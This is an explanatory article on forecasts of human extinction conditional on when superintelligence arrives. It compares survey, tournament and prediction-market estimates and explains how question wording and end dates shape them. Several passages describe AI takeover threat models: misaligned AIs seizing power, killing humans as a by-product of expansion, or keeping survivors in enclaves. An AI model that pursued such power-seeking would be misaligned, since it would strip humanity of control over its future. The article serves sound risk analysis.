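# Forecasts of human extinction given early arrival of superintelligence

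## What does it mean to forecast extinction given the date superintelligence arrives?

A forecast of human extinction given the arrival of superintelligence is an estimate of the probability that all humans die if someone builds artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than the best human minds. Many of these forecasts also assume that superintelligence arrives in or by a certain year. The forecasters include AI researchers, philosophers, and superforecasters, who are generalists with top records on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments. Most forecasters who give estimates for more than one date give a higher risk for earlier arrival.

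Forecasts of extinction given the date superintelligence arrives are judgements, because no one has yet built a superintelligence and there are no past cases from which to calculate a probability. The forecasts differ greatly, partly because people disagree about the world and partly because they have different machines and different disasters in mind without realizing it.

### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

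Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do. Forecasters have no agreed test for it, and each forecast uses its own. A 2014 survey, for instance, asked experts when a machine would match or beat an ordinary person in most occupations.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans in practically every field. The definition in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) explicitly includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a program that outperforms everyone only at chess or proving theorems would not qualify.

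Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some surveys define this change as growth in world output above a threshold. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, for example if companies could cheaply run very large numbers of human-level systems.

These three things may arrive years apart. In the 2014 survey, as McAleese reports it, the median expert gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level machines within two years and a 75% chance that it would do so within thirty. Forecasters call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, which is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. So a forecast of AGI by 2030 is also a forecast of ASI by 2030 only if the forecaster expects a fast takeoff.

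AI might become dangerous before it reaches any of these thresholds. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that an AI can become very dangerous without matching all human capabilities, as long as it surpasses enough of them (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). If he is right, a forecast that starts from the arrival of ASI leaves out part of the risk from AI.

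### Extinction, existential catastrophe and takeover

Extinction means the death of all humans. Some forecasts use a looser definition, a population below 5,000, which would count humanity as extinct even if a few villages survived.

Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it in *The Precipice* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. One possible route to it is AI takeover. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. He excludes power that AIs gain through deals with humans if the AIs largely keep to the terms. An AI is misaligned when it acts against what its developers intended, and alignment is the work of preventing that.

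An AI takeover that leaves survivors is an existential catastrophe without extinction. For example, AI systems could hold all power and keep humans alive in a protected enclave. People would permanently lose their say over the future without anyone having to die. *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* in the Hindustan Times mentions gentler versions, in which people gradually cede control until they no longer understand where they are heading, or AI systems keep them much as people keep pets.

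People disagree about how often an AI takeover would end in human extinction. Greenblatt guesses about 25%, with around half of all living people dying on average. He expects that an AI with all the power and no interest in humans would kill everyone as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he also thinks that sparing them would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a very slight wish to keep people alive could be enough. A commenter on his post found this reasoning sound but put the chance of the AI having even that slight wish at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction the usual result of takeover. Reading a takeover forecast as an extinction forecast assumes that takeover would nearly always kill everyone, which Greenblatt disputes.

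Extinction can also happen without an AI takeover. For example, a person might use a capable but obedient AI to design a virus that kills everyone.

### Conditional and unconditional risk

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds ASI this century, and a 10% chance of extinction if that happens. Out of a hundred equally likely ways the century could go, ASI would arrive in fifty, and in five of those fifty it would kill everyone.

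If ASI arrives in 50 of 100 possible cases, and 5 of those 50 end badly, the conditional risk is the share of bad outcomes among the cases in which ASI arrives, which is 5 in 50, or 10%. The unconditional risk is the share among all the cases, which is 5 in 100, or 5%. It equals the conditional risk multiplied by the 50% chance that ASI arrives.

This sum is correct only if AI causes no extinction in the fifty cases where ASI never arrives. If weaker AI caused extinction in one of those fifty, perhaps through the engineered virus, the unconditional risk would be 6%.

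Forecasters can give the same unconditional probability of extinction while disagreeing about how likely ASI is to arrive and how likely it is to kill everyone if it does. Suppose three people all put the risk of extinction from ASI this century at 5%. The first is the forecaster above. The second is certain that ASI is coming and gives it a 5% chance of killing everyone. The third gives ASI only a 5% chance of arriving but is sure that it would kill everyone. If a laboratory announced a working superintelligence tomorrow, and all three believed it, the first would move to 10%, the second would stay at 5%, and the third would move to 100%.

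Specialists also mix forecasts that assume ASI arrives with forecasts that don't. On the question of how likely ASI is to cause an existential catastrophe, McAleese cites an 18% average from the 2014 survey and a 10% estimate from Ord. The 18% is conditional on human-level machines existing. Ord's 10% covers the whole 21st century, including the chance that ASI doesn't arrive, and also accounts for the effort he expects people to put into making AI safe. McAleese recognizes the issue of arrival and calls Ord's figure reasonable on the assumption that ASI is very likely to come this century, in which case the two kinds of forecast would be nearly equal.

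### What people mean by "P(doom)"

Much of the public discussion uses "P(doom)" as shorthand for the probability that AI brings disaster. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving early, and extinction a 10% chance if it does, could honestly give their P(doom) as either 10%, the conditional probability, or 5%, the probability that both happen. People quote both kinds of figure as P(doom).

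*Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) urges people worried about AI to drop the term, partly for this reason. King has seen it used for the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, the chance of death shortly after AGI if AGI arrives, and the chance of death shortly after superintelligence if that arrives. Whether today's language models can lead to AGI matters a great deal for the first figure but much less for the last, which depends on how hard a superintelligence would be to align. A comment on the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that someone who expects current models to fall short of AGI, and real AGI to be hard to align, could consistently give a high figure for 2100 and a low one for 2030.

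The word "doom" is no clearer than the condition. Another of King's readers imagined Alice and Bob, who both think it at least about 90% likely that humans lose control of the future and both doubt that AI would kill everyone. Alice reports a P(doom) of 90%, but Bob takes "doom" to mean extinction and reports 5%, so they wrongly believe they disagree.

Forecasts sometimes differ because people disagree about the risk, not only because they define it differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that extinction is close to guaranteed if anyone builds superintelligence. A reviewer, in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, puts his P(doom) at 2.6%, defined as misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. The two claims aren't directly comparable, because the reviewer's figure isn't stated as conditional on superintelligence being built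 and it includes disempowerment as well as extinction. But the reviewer also rejects the book's thesis outright, so the two sides would still disagree if they used the same definitions.

In September 2026, numbers of this kind reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at its rival OpenAI, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, reported Hubinger's figure alongside older ones from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It also quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board. Samuel Marks, another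 Anthropic researcher, also made a statement, which appears in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

| Who | Outcome | Condition | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | All humans die | None stated | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | None stated | Possibly the next few years | "Could" happen |
| Christiano | Permanent loss of control, after which most people could die | Someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment | None stated | He expects the loss of control |
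| Hinton | Extinction | None stated | None stated | 10–20% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | 25% |

No two rows describe the same event over the same period. Hubinger's forecast is the most precise, but the summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes its period to "this decade", which is less than half as long as the one he gave.

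Many rejected the warning altogether, including the Pentagon, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. The optimists in the L.A. Times article argued that people have generally fixed dangerous technologies as problems emerged, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. Others suspected the warning was marketing, as Anthropic and OpenAI were both nearing stock market listings. According to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Hinton said that anyone who gives such probabilities, including him, is "really just making a wild guess".

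### Risk as a function of the arrival date

A single conditional risk, like the 10% in the example, is the same whenever ASI arrives, but an arrival in 2028 might be very different from one in 2080. Two functions allow the risk to depend on the arrival date.

The first is the timeline forecast, f(t), the probability that ASI arrives in year t. The second is the risk by arrival date, r(t), the probability of extinction if ASI arrives in year t. The unconditional risk is the average of r(t) over all possible years, weighted by f(t). Under the same assumption as before, any probability that ASI never arrives adds nothing to this risk.

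McAleese gives a simple example of a risk curve, though for existential catastrophe rather than extinction. He guessed that an ASI built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. That puts the risk at 42% for an ASI arriving in 2030 and 22% for one arriving in 2050. He describes both guesses as very uncertain, and he chose a straight line because he could not tell how the influences on progress would combine.

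Tying the risk to an arrival date makes sense because of a distinction McAleese takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The danger from asteroids or nuclear war builds up year after year, so it is well described by a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. The danger from ASI, on this view, spikes when the first one appears. Afterwards, either the catastrophe has occurred or an aligned ASI guards against further ones. If that is correct, the state of the world around the time of arrival matters far more than how many years go by.

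The slope of r(t) determines how much news about AI progress should change a forecast of extinction. Suppose forecasters who expected ASI in the 2060s learn that it is likely to come in the 2030s. If r(t) is flat, the risk for the century hardly changes, since the same danger comes sooner. If r(t) falls with time, earlier arrival also means a higher risk. Moving ten percentage points of probability from a late date with a 5% risk to an early one with a 20% risk adds one and a half percentage points to the total risk, although ASI is no more likely to arrive. People who keep a timeline and a P(doom) as separate numbers, and revise only the timeline when a new model surprises them, will miss this increase in risk.

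Some of the September statements suggest such a slope. In a second post, which International Business Times also reported, Hubinger rated the risk from current models as low and said he was worried about superintelligence from AI that improves itself, a process moving "faster than we thought". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Both men connect speed with danger, but neither said in these statements what the risk would be if superintelligence took another twenty years. The slope of r(t) can only be estimated from forecasters who have given a risk for more than one date.

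## What numbers have forecasters given for different arrival dates?

Very few people have estimated the risk for more than one arrival date. The first attempts to collect such estimates, in 2022, concerned AGI rather than superintelligence, and existential catastrophe rather than extinction. Forecasters have since produced many more estimates of the risk from AI, but most assume a single arrival date or give none.

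### Risk by arrival period

In September 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland asked readers of the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived in each of five periods (elifland 2022, *Forecasting thread*). Many regular readers of these forums already worry about AI. Lifland knew of no earlier survey that had asked how the risk varies with the arrival date.

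His own answers were lower for later arrival dates: 65% if AGI arrived before 2025, 60% for 2025 to 2030, 55% for 2030 to 2040, 50% for 2040 to 2060, and 45% after 2060. He labelled these figures exploratory. He had started from an overall risk of about 50% and then asked himself how humanity might succeed in the other half of cases.

Lifland gave a 10% chance that alignment turns out to be fairly easy and common-sense precautions are enough. In that case the arrival date would hardly matter, though a very early one might hurt a little. He gave another 20% to researchers solving alignment mainly through hard technical work, probably using weaker AIs to help align stronger ones. He guessed that the date matters most in this case, because a later arrival leaves more time to do the work and bring new people into the field. But he wasn't sure how much a later arrival would help, since it doesn't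 necessarily give researchers more time with systems strong enough to be worth studying.

In the remaining 20%, technical work succeeds only because companies and governments coordinate to slow down, and researchers get a long time with systems that are useful to study but too weak to cause a catastrophe. Lifland was unsure whether extra years would make this more or less likely, but settled on slightly more likely. Extra years would probably bring more warning shots, meaning smaller AI accidents that alert people to the danger. But they could also put developers with no interest in alignment in the lead and make coordination harder.

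This explains why his estimate of the risk falls slowly as the arrival date gets later. It drops by ten points between arrival in the late 2020s and arrival in about 2050, less than half as fast as in the straight line McAleese drew in the same year.

Lifland's readers gave forecasts that fall much more steeply than his as the arrival date gets later. Each question shows between 40 and 43 answers, including Lifland's own. The medians are 87% for AGI before 2025, about 75% for 2025 to 2030, 65% for the 2030s, 46% for 2040 to 2060, and 34% after 2060. One participant accidentally voted twice, but counting him once moves no median by more than a point. Not everyone answered every question, but that doesn't explain the fall, because the thirty or so people who answered all five have almost the same medians as the full group for the earliest and latest periods.

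Individual answers vary widely. For an arrival between 2025 and 2030, Greenblatt gave 53% and Katja Grace, who has led surveys of AI researchers, gave 12%. For an arrival after 2060, they gave 28% and 4%. Two readers instead gave higher risks for later arrival. One put the risk at 28% for AGI before 2025 and 63% for AGI after 2060, and the other went from 25% to 45%. Neither explained their numbers on the thread.

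Anyone could answer the poll, and there was no reward for accuracy. People who answer a poll about AI catastrophe are likely to be more worried than most, so the size of these medians is poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. The decline in estimates for later arrival dates is harder to explain by who took part, because several readers with very low estimates showed it too.

Lifland's poll also left AGI undefined. One reader asked in the thread which definition he was using and got no reply there. A weak kind of AGI might not be able to cause a catastrophe, and Lifland said in another comment that he wasn't confident the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause one, especially if the definition was undemanding.

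Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, was the participant who voted twice. He gave 90% for an arrival between 2025 and 2030 and 50% for both periods after 2040. In a comment on Lifland's thread, he said his late figures were higher than he had expected. He had often said that things would probably be fine if the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, who expected AGI later than he did, were right about the timing. But he thought they were probably wrong, so when he imagined AGI arriving in 2042, he considered both worlds where they had been right and "weird" worlds, such as one in which a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a fifteen-year ban on AI that lasts until North Korea builds it. He thought such a world would be more dangerous than the one Cotra expected, since AI would be cheaper to build by then and the takeoff would be faster.

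Kokotajlo's comment shows that a forecast of the risk from late arrival depends on what the forecaster thinks caused the delay. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could give different risks for 2042 if one imagines slow research and the other imagines a ban that fails. Kokotajlo added that he was fairly confident about the risk from early arrival but very unconfident about the risk from late arrival.

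In October 2022 Lifland's question moved to Metaculus, a website that scores its members' forecasts for accuracy. The resulting page from 2022, Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend*, lists the risk as 50% for AGI by the end of 2024, 50% for 2025 to 2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059, and 15% for 2060 to 2099. These figures also fall with later arrival, but they may not represent the Metaculus community's view. They appear under the heading "My Prediction" with no count of forecasters, so they could be one person's entries, and the two values of 50% could be the position of a slider that nobody moved. Until someone confirms where the figures came from, they add little to the answers on Lifland's thread.

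### Risk given AGI by 2070

In 2022, two groups of experienced forecasters estimated the risk on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070, without specifying a year. Their estimates average over every arrival date up to then, so they can't show how the risk changes with the date, but they do show how much good forecasters disagree about the level of risk.

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group that Lifland started with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere. It recruited most of its members for their strong records on public forecasting sites. The FTX Foundation, a charitable funder, asked the group for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI if someone develops AGI by 2070. The foundation counted AI systems as AGI only if they transformed the world about as much as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour would.

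Eleven members, including Lifland, answered. Their combined estimate was 38%, and individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%.

Lifland combined the forecasts by removing the highest and the lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. For example, forecasts of 10% and 50% have odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. The product of these odds is 1/9, and its square root is 1/3. Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%, a little below the ordinary average of 30%.

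Some of the group had joined through social connections, and Samotsvety has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and in which worry about AI is common. Lifland therefore calculated a separate figure, 23%, for the five members who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the gap suggests that some of the 38% reflects shared background. The forecasters had no time to write out their reasoning, so nobody can check it.

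The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was larger and more formal. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Rose Hadshar and the institute describe four stages in which participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The institute offered prizes for good written reasons for forecasts and, on questions about the distant future, also rewarded those who best predicted the other participants' answers.

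The median superforecaster in the tournament gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. These forecasts did not assume that AGI arrives. The institute asked participants to assume AGI or transformative AI by 2070 only in a follow-up survey. It defined AGI almost exactly as the FTX Foundation had, and counted transformative AI as having arrived once world output in a year exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%.

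In total, 78 superforecasters and between 21 and 23 experts answered the follow-up survey. The table below shows their median forecasts, with their unconditional forecasts in the first row.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
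| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Hadshar and the institute conclude that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecast of extinction from AI when they assume AGI or transformative AI by 2070. The wording of the questions casts doubt on this. Participants in the tournament were asked for the probability that *AI* causes extinction, but participants in the follow-up were asked to assume AGI by 2070 and give "the probability of human extinction", with no mention of a cause. Anyone who took the follow-up question literally would have counted extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases.

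The tournament had also asked about extinction from any cause by 2100. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Each group later gave the same median on the assumption of AGI by 2070, so on a literal reading, assuming AGI did not raise either group's median.

That reading may instead understate how much assuming AGI raised the forecasts. The 1% and 6% come from the whole tournament, but only some participants answered the follow-up, and the superforecasters who did were less worried about AI than superforecasters in the tournament as a whole. Their median for extinction from all causes might also have been below 1%, in which case assuming AGI did raise it. The experts' figures are even less comparable, because the 6% for all causes pools AI specialists with experts on nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers.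 Some participants may also have thought the question about AGI covered only extinction from AI.

Still, a change of wording could easily have produced most of the jump. Superforecasters' separate medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear weapons, about 0.012% for natural and engineered pathogens together, and 0.0043% for disasters that humans don't cause. These add up to about 0.47%. When asked about all causes at once, the superforecasters gave 1%, more than twice as much. Separate medians don't have to add up to the overall median, and the list leaves out some dangers, but the broad question clearly drew a higher answer even without any assumption about AGI.

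The conditional answers are more useful as upper limits. Superforecasters gave a median of 1% for extinction from all causes, assuming AGI by 2070, so they would have given at most 1% for extinction from AI. Samotsvety gave 38% using nearly the same year and definition of AGI, but for an outcome that is broader than extinction and has no end date. Greenblatt's guess that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction would only lower the 38% to about 10%, even if every catastrophe were a takeover. Most of the remaining gap is probably real disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be.

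### Risk in the years after AGI

Metaculus also has a question about extinction alone, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, which a member opened in July 2024 (will_aldred, 2024). By October 2025, 142 people had answered, and their combined forecast was 2%. The forecast is conditional on AGI but not on a particular arrival date, since the five years begin whenever AGI arrives. However, the question closes at the start of 2036, so the full five years would fit only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. Forecasters may therefore have had an early arrival in mind.

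The points that Metaculus awards are a weak incentive here, since nobody would be alive to collect them for having predicted extinction.

Metaculus forecasters also gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. 71 of them forecast when the last human would die, assuming an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300. Their median was February 2046, with a range from May 2033 to 2086. Forecasters who expect AGI fairly soon will also expect any AI catastrophe fairly soon, even if they think a late AGI would be just as deadly, so these dates are not good evidence that early arrival is more dangerous.

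The highest figure from a public forecasting site is 45%, the April 2025 price of "Doom if AGI by 2040?" on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with play money. The market was listed as a related question on Manifold's *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers after AGI is reached?*, and the listing didn't define doom or show the number of traders. If traders took doom to mean more than extinction, the 45% need not conflict with the 2% on Metaculus. If there were only a few traders, the price could also be far from any considered opinion.

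The listing appeared on the page for a different forecast, about what AI researchers will think once AGI exists. Traders there gave a 67% chance that the researchers' median P(doom) would be above 10%, and a 25% chance that it would be above 20%, so they expected it to fall between 10% and 20%. On this market, doom means extinction or something similarly bad.

### Fast and slow progress in the surveys of 2025 and 2026

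The Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed a much larger group through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public as AI develops (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The experts were computer scientists, people working in industry, economists and staff of policy think tanks.

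The round most relevant to arrival dates took place in May and June 2026 and is reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Participants gave forecasts for a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. They gave one forecast assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, which is close to an early arrival of superintelligence.

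The median expert gave a 0.08% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow world, and 1%, 5% and 10% in the rapid world. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt.

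This survey also asked about AI and about all causes separately, which avoided the ambiguity of 2022. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. The institute also calculated what share of the total risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two thirds under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

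The fivefold increase still isn't the slope of r(t), because comparing the two scenarios mixes the effect of a later arrival with the effect of no arrival. If progress is slow up to 2030, superintelligence might never arrive. An expert who thinks superintelligence is equally dangerous at any date, but much less likely to come at all if progress is slow, would still give a lower risk for the slow scenario.

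*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) objects that in the panel's slowest scenario, as described in an earlier round, AI in 2030 is already nearly AGI or AGI outright. If participants in 2026 saw the same description, they were comparing something close to AGI in 2030 with something beyond it, and they might have given an even lower estimate for a truly late arrival.

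Most of the experts didn't expect the rapid world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from a round a few weeks earlier, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the panel does agree, the median expert expected that to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. AGI here meant a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Murphy and colleagues similarly found that nearly all the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies have said about imminent superintelligence. So the experts' 10%, like Kokotajlo's figures for the 2040s, is a forecast for a world that would surprise the people forecasting it. People have usually thought less about such worlds,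 and may change their minds if one arrives.

People who work on AI safety gave much higher estimates in February 2026, before a summit on existential risk. The organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Half of these people thought AGI, defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, was more likely than not by 2033.

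In the survey of summit attendees, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. With only 59 people, a correlation at least that strong would turn up by chance about one time in twenty if the two were unrelated. Respondents weren't asked how the risk would change if AGI came earlier or later, so the correlation compares different people, whereas r(t) compares one person's answers for different dates. Someone can expect AGI in 2029 and put the risk at 60% while believing that another decade wouldn't change the risk.

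The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier paper *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, who discussed their differences at length. After these discussions, the worried group still gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The question had an end date but no arrival date for superintelligence, so these forecasts also don't show how much either group thought timing matters.

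A few individuals have since given forecasts for different arrival dates. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of human extinction at 80% if someone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, assuming short to medium timelines. If superintelligence were thirty years away, the commenter could see a good argument for a risk below 25%. This is one person's passing remark, but it is one of the very few forecasts of extinction from superintelligence that cover more than one arrival date.

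Scott Alexander came close to giving separate numbers for different arrival dates in *My AI Opinions*, published in Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. His median date for AI that could do 90% of knowledge work is 2034. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate the human population, assuming companies keep up their current safety efforts. He would raise this to 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage. He also estimates that P(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that had plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team rushed by its company. Only part of that difference can come from timing, because the better team also has more talent, computing power and support.

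### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Date | Outcome | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | September 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI | AGI before 2025; 2025–30; 2030–40; 2040–60; after 2060 | 65%; 60%; 55%; 50%; 45% |
| Readers of his thread (40–43 answers) | From September 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI | The same five periods | 87%; 75%; 65%; 46%; 34% |
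| Metaculus (forecasters unconfirmed) | From October 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI | AGI by end of 2024; 2025–29; 2030–39; 2040–59; 2060–99 | 50%; 50%; 28%; 16%; 15% |
| Samotsvety (11) | 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI | AGI by 2070 | 38% |
| Tournament superforecasters (78) | After October 2022 | Extinction by 2100, cause not stated | AGI by 2070 | 1% |
| Tournament experts (23) | After October 2022 | Extinction by 2100, cause not stated | AGI by 2070 | 6% |
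| Manifold | April 2025 | "Doom", undefined in the listing | AGI by 2040 | 45% |
| Metaculus members (142) | October 2025 | Extinction within five years of AGI | AGI, no date given | 2% |
| AI safety leaders (59) | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | None | 25% |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030; slow progress by 2030 | 10%; 2% |
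| Forum commenter | Undated | Extinction | ASI fairly soon; ASI in thirty years | 80%; perhaps below 25% |

Wherever the table has more than one estimate in a row, the risk is lower for the later or slower arrival. Among Lifland's readers, the risk falls by 53 percentage points between the earliest and the latest period, which is a drop by a factor of about two and a half. Among the panel's experts, it falls by only 8 points between rapid and slow progress, but that is a drop by a factor of five. The change in percentage points is more useful for judging what a delay would be worth, because it measures how much risk the delay would remove. By that measure, the experts see far less to gain from slower progress than Lifland's readers do from a later arrival.

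## How do the wording and end date of the question change the answer?

A forecaster can give a higher risk for earlier arrival without believing that an early superintelligence is more dangerous than a late one. If the question has a fixed end date, such as 2100, an early superintelligence has more years to cause a catastrophe before that date.

### Fixed end dates

Suppose that once ASI exists, it has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year, whenever it arrives. If it arrives in 2030, humanity has to survive 70 years to reach 2100. The chance of that is 0.99 to the power of 70, or about 50%, so the risk of extinction by 2100 is also about 50%. If ASI arrives in 2060, humanity has to survive only 40 years, and the risk is about 33%. The risk over the first ten years after arrival is about 9.6% in both cases, but someone who saw only the figures for 2100 would think the forecaster considered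 early arrival much more dangerous.

Now suppose ASI has a 40% chance of killing everyone within months of arriving and is otherwise harmless. The risk by 2100 is then 40% for both arrival dates, and the end date matters only if ASI arrives just before it.

Many forecasters probably expect some risk at arrival and some in each year after it. For example, a 20% risk at arrival followed by 0.5% a year gives a 44% risk of extinction by 2100 if superintelligence arrives in 2030, and 35% if it arrives in 2060. The nine-point difference is entirely due to the end date, because arrival in 2030 leaves 30 more years of risk before 2100.

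Participants in the 2022 tournament answered the same question for 2100 and for 2200, which offers some evidence of how they spread the risk over time. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction rose from 1% to 3% with the later end date, and the experts' rose from 6% to 7%. If AGI arrived in 2050, the later end date would triple the years at risk, from 50 to 150. At a constant annual risk, a 1% chance over 50 years becomes almost exactly 3% over 150, which matches the superforecasters' answers. A 6% chance would become 17%, far more than the experts' 7%, so the experts seem to have expected most of the danger fairly soon after AGI arrived. The superforecasters' pattern may have little to do with AI, though, since the question covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, which is a danger in every year.

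End dates may also explain part of the disagreement between the worried and sceptical groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together. The worried group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. For a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, they gave 40% and 30%. This set included extinction, large falls in population and very low self-reported well-being. Because both the outcome and the end date changed, it is unclear how much each affected the forecasts. But the institute found that the worried group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

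The Metaculus version of the question runs until 2125, which leaves about a century after superintelligence arrives if it does so in the late 2020s, but as little as 25 years if it arrives in 2099. If forecasters expected the danger to continue long after arrival, this difference could explain some of the fall in their estimates of extinction for later arrival dates. Lifland's poll had no end date, so its lower figures for later arrival must have another cause.

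Asking about a fixed number of years after arrival removes this effect, but a short window can miss slow disasters. Greenblatt's guess that a quarter of AI takeovers would end in extinction covers the 300 years after the takeover. He expects most of the deaths within a few years but thinks full extinction could take considerably longer.

### "By" a date and "in" a period

A forecast of the risk if AGI arrives "by 2040" averages the risk for every arrival date up to 2040, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each date is. Lifland gave both the probability that AGI arrives in each of five periods and the risk if it does, so readers can combine his figures into a forecast for AGI arriving by the end of a given period.

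| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Risk if AGI arrives in it | Risk if AGI arrives by the end of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 65% |
| 2025–30 | 8% | 60% | 61% |
| 2030–40 | 28% | 55% | 56% |
| 2040–60 | 25% | 50% | 54% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 50% |

For AGI by 2030, the answer is 61%, the average of 65% with a weight of 1 and 60% with a weight of 8. For AGI by 2040, adding the third period with a weight of 28 lowers the average to 56%. Lifland gave AGI a 37% chance of arriving by 2040, and 28 of those 37 points fall in the 2030s. His figure for "AGI by 2040" is therefore mostly a forecast about the 2030s and a poor guide to what he would expect if AGI came in 2027.

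From the first row to the last, the risk also drops less in the last column (15 points) than in the one before it (20 points), because each "by" figure still includes the earlier, riskier periods.

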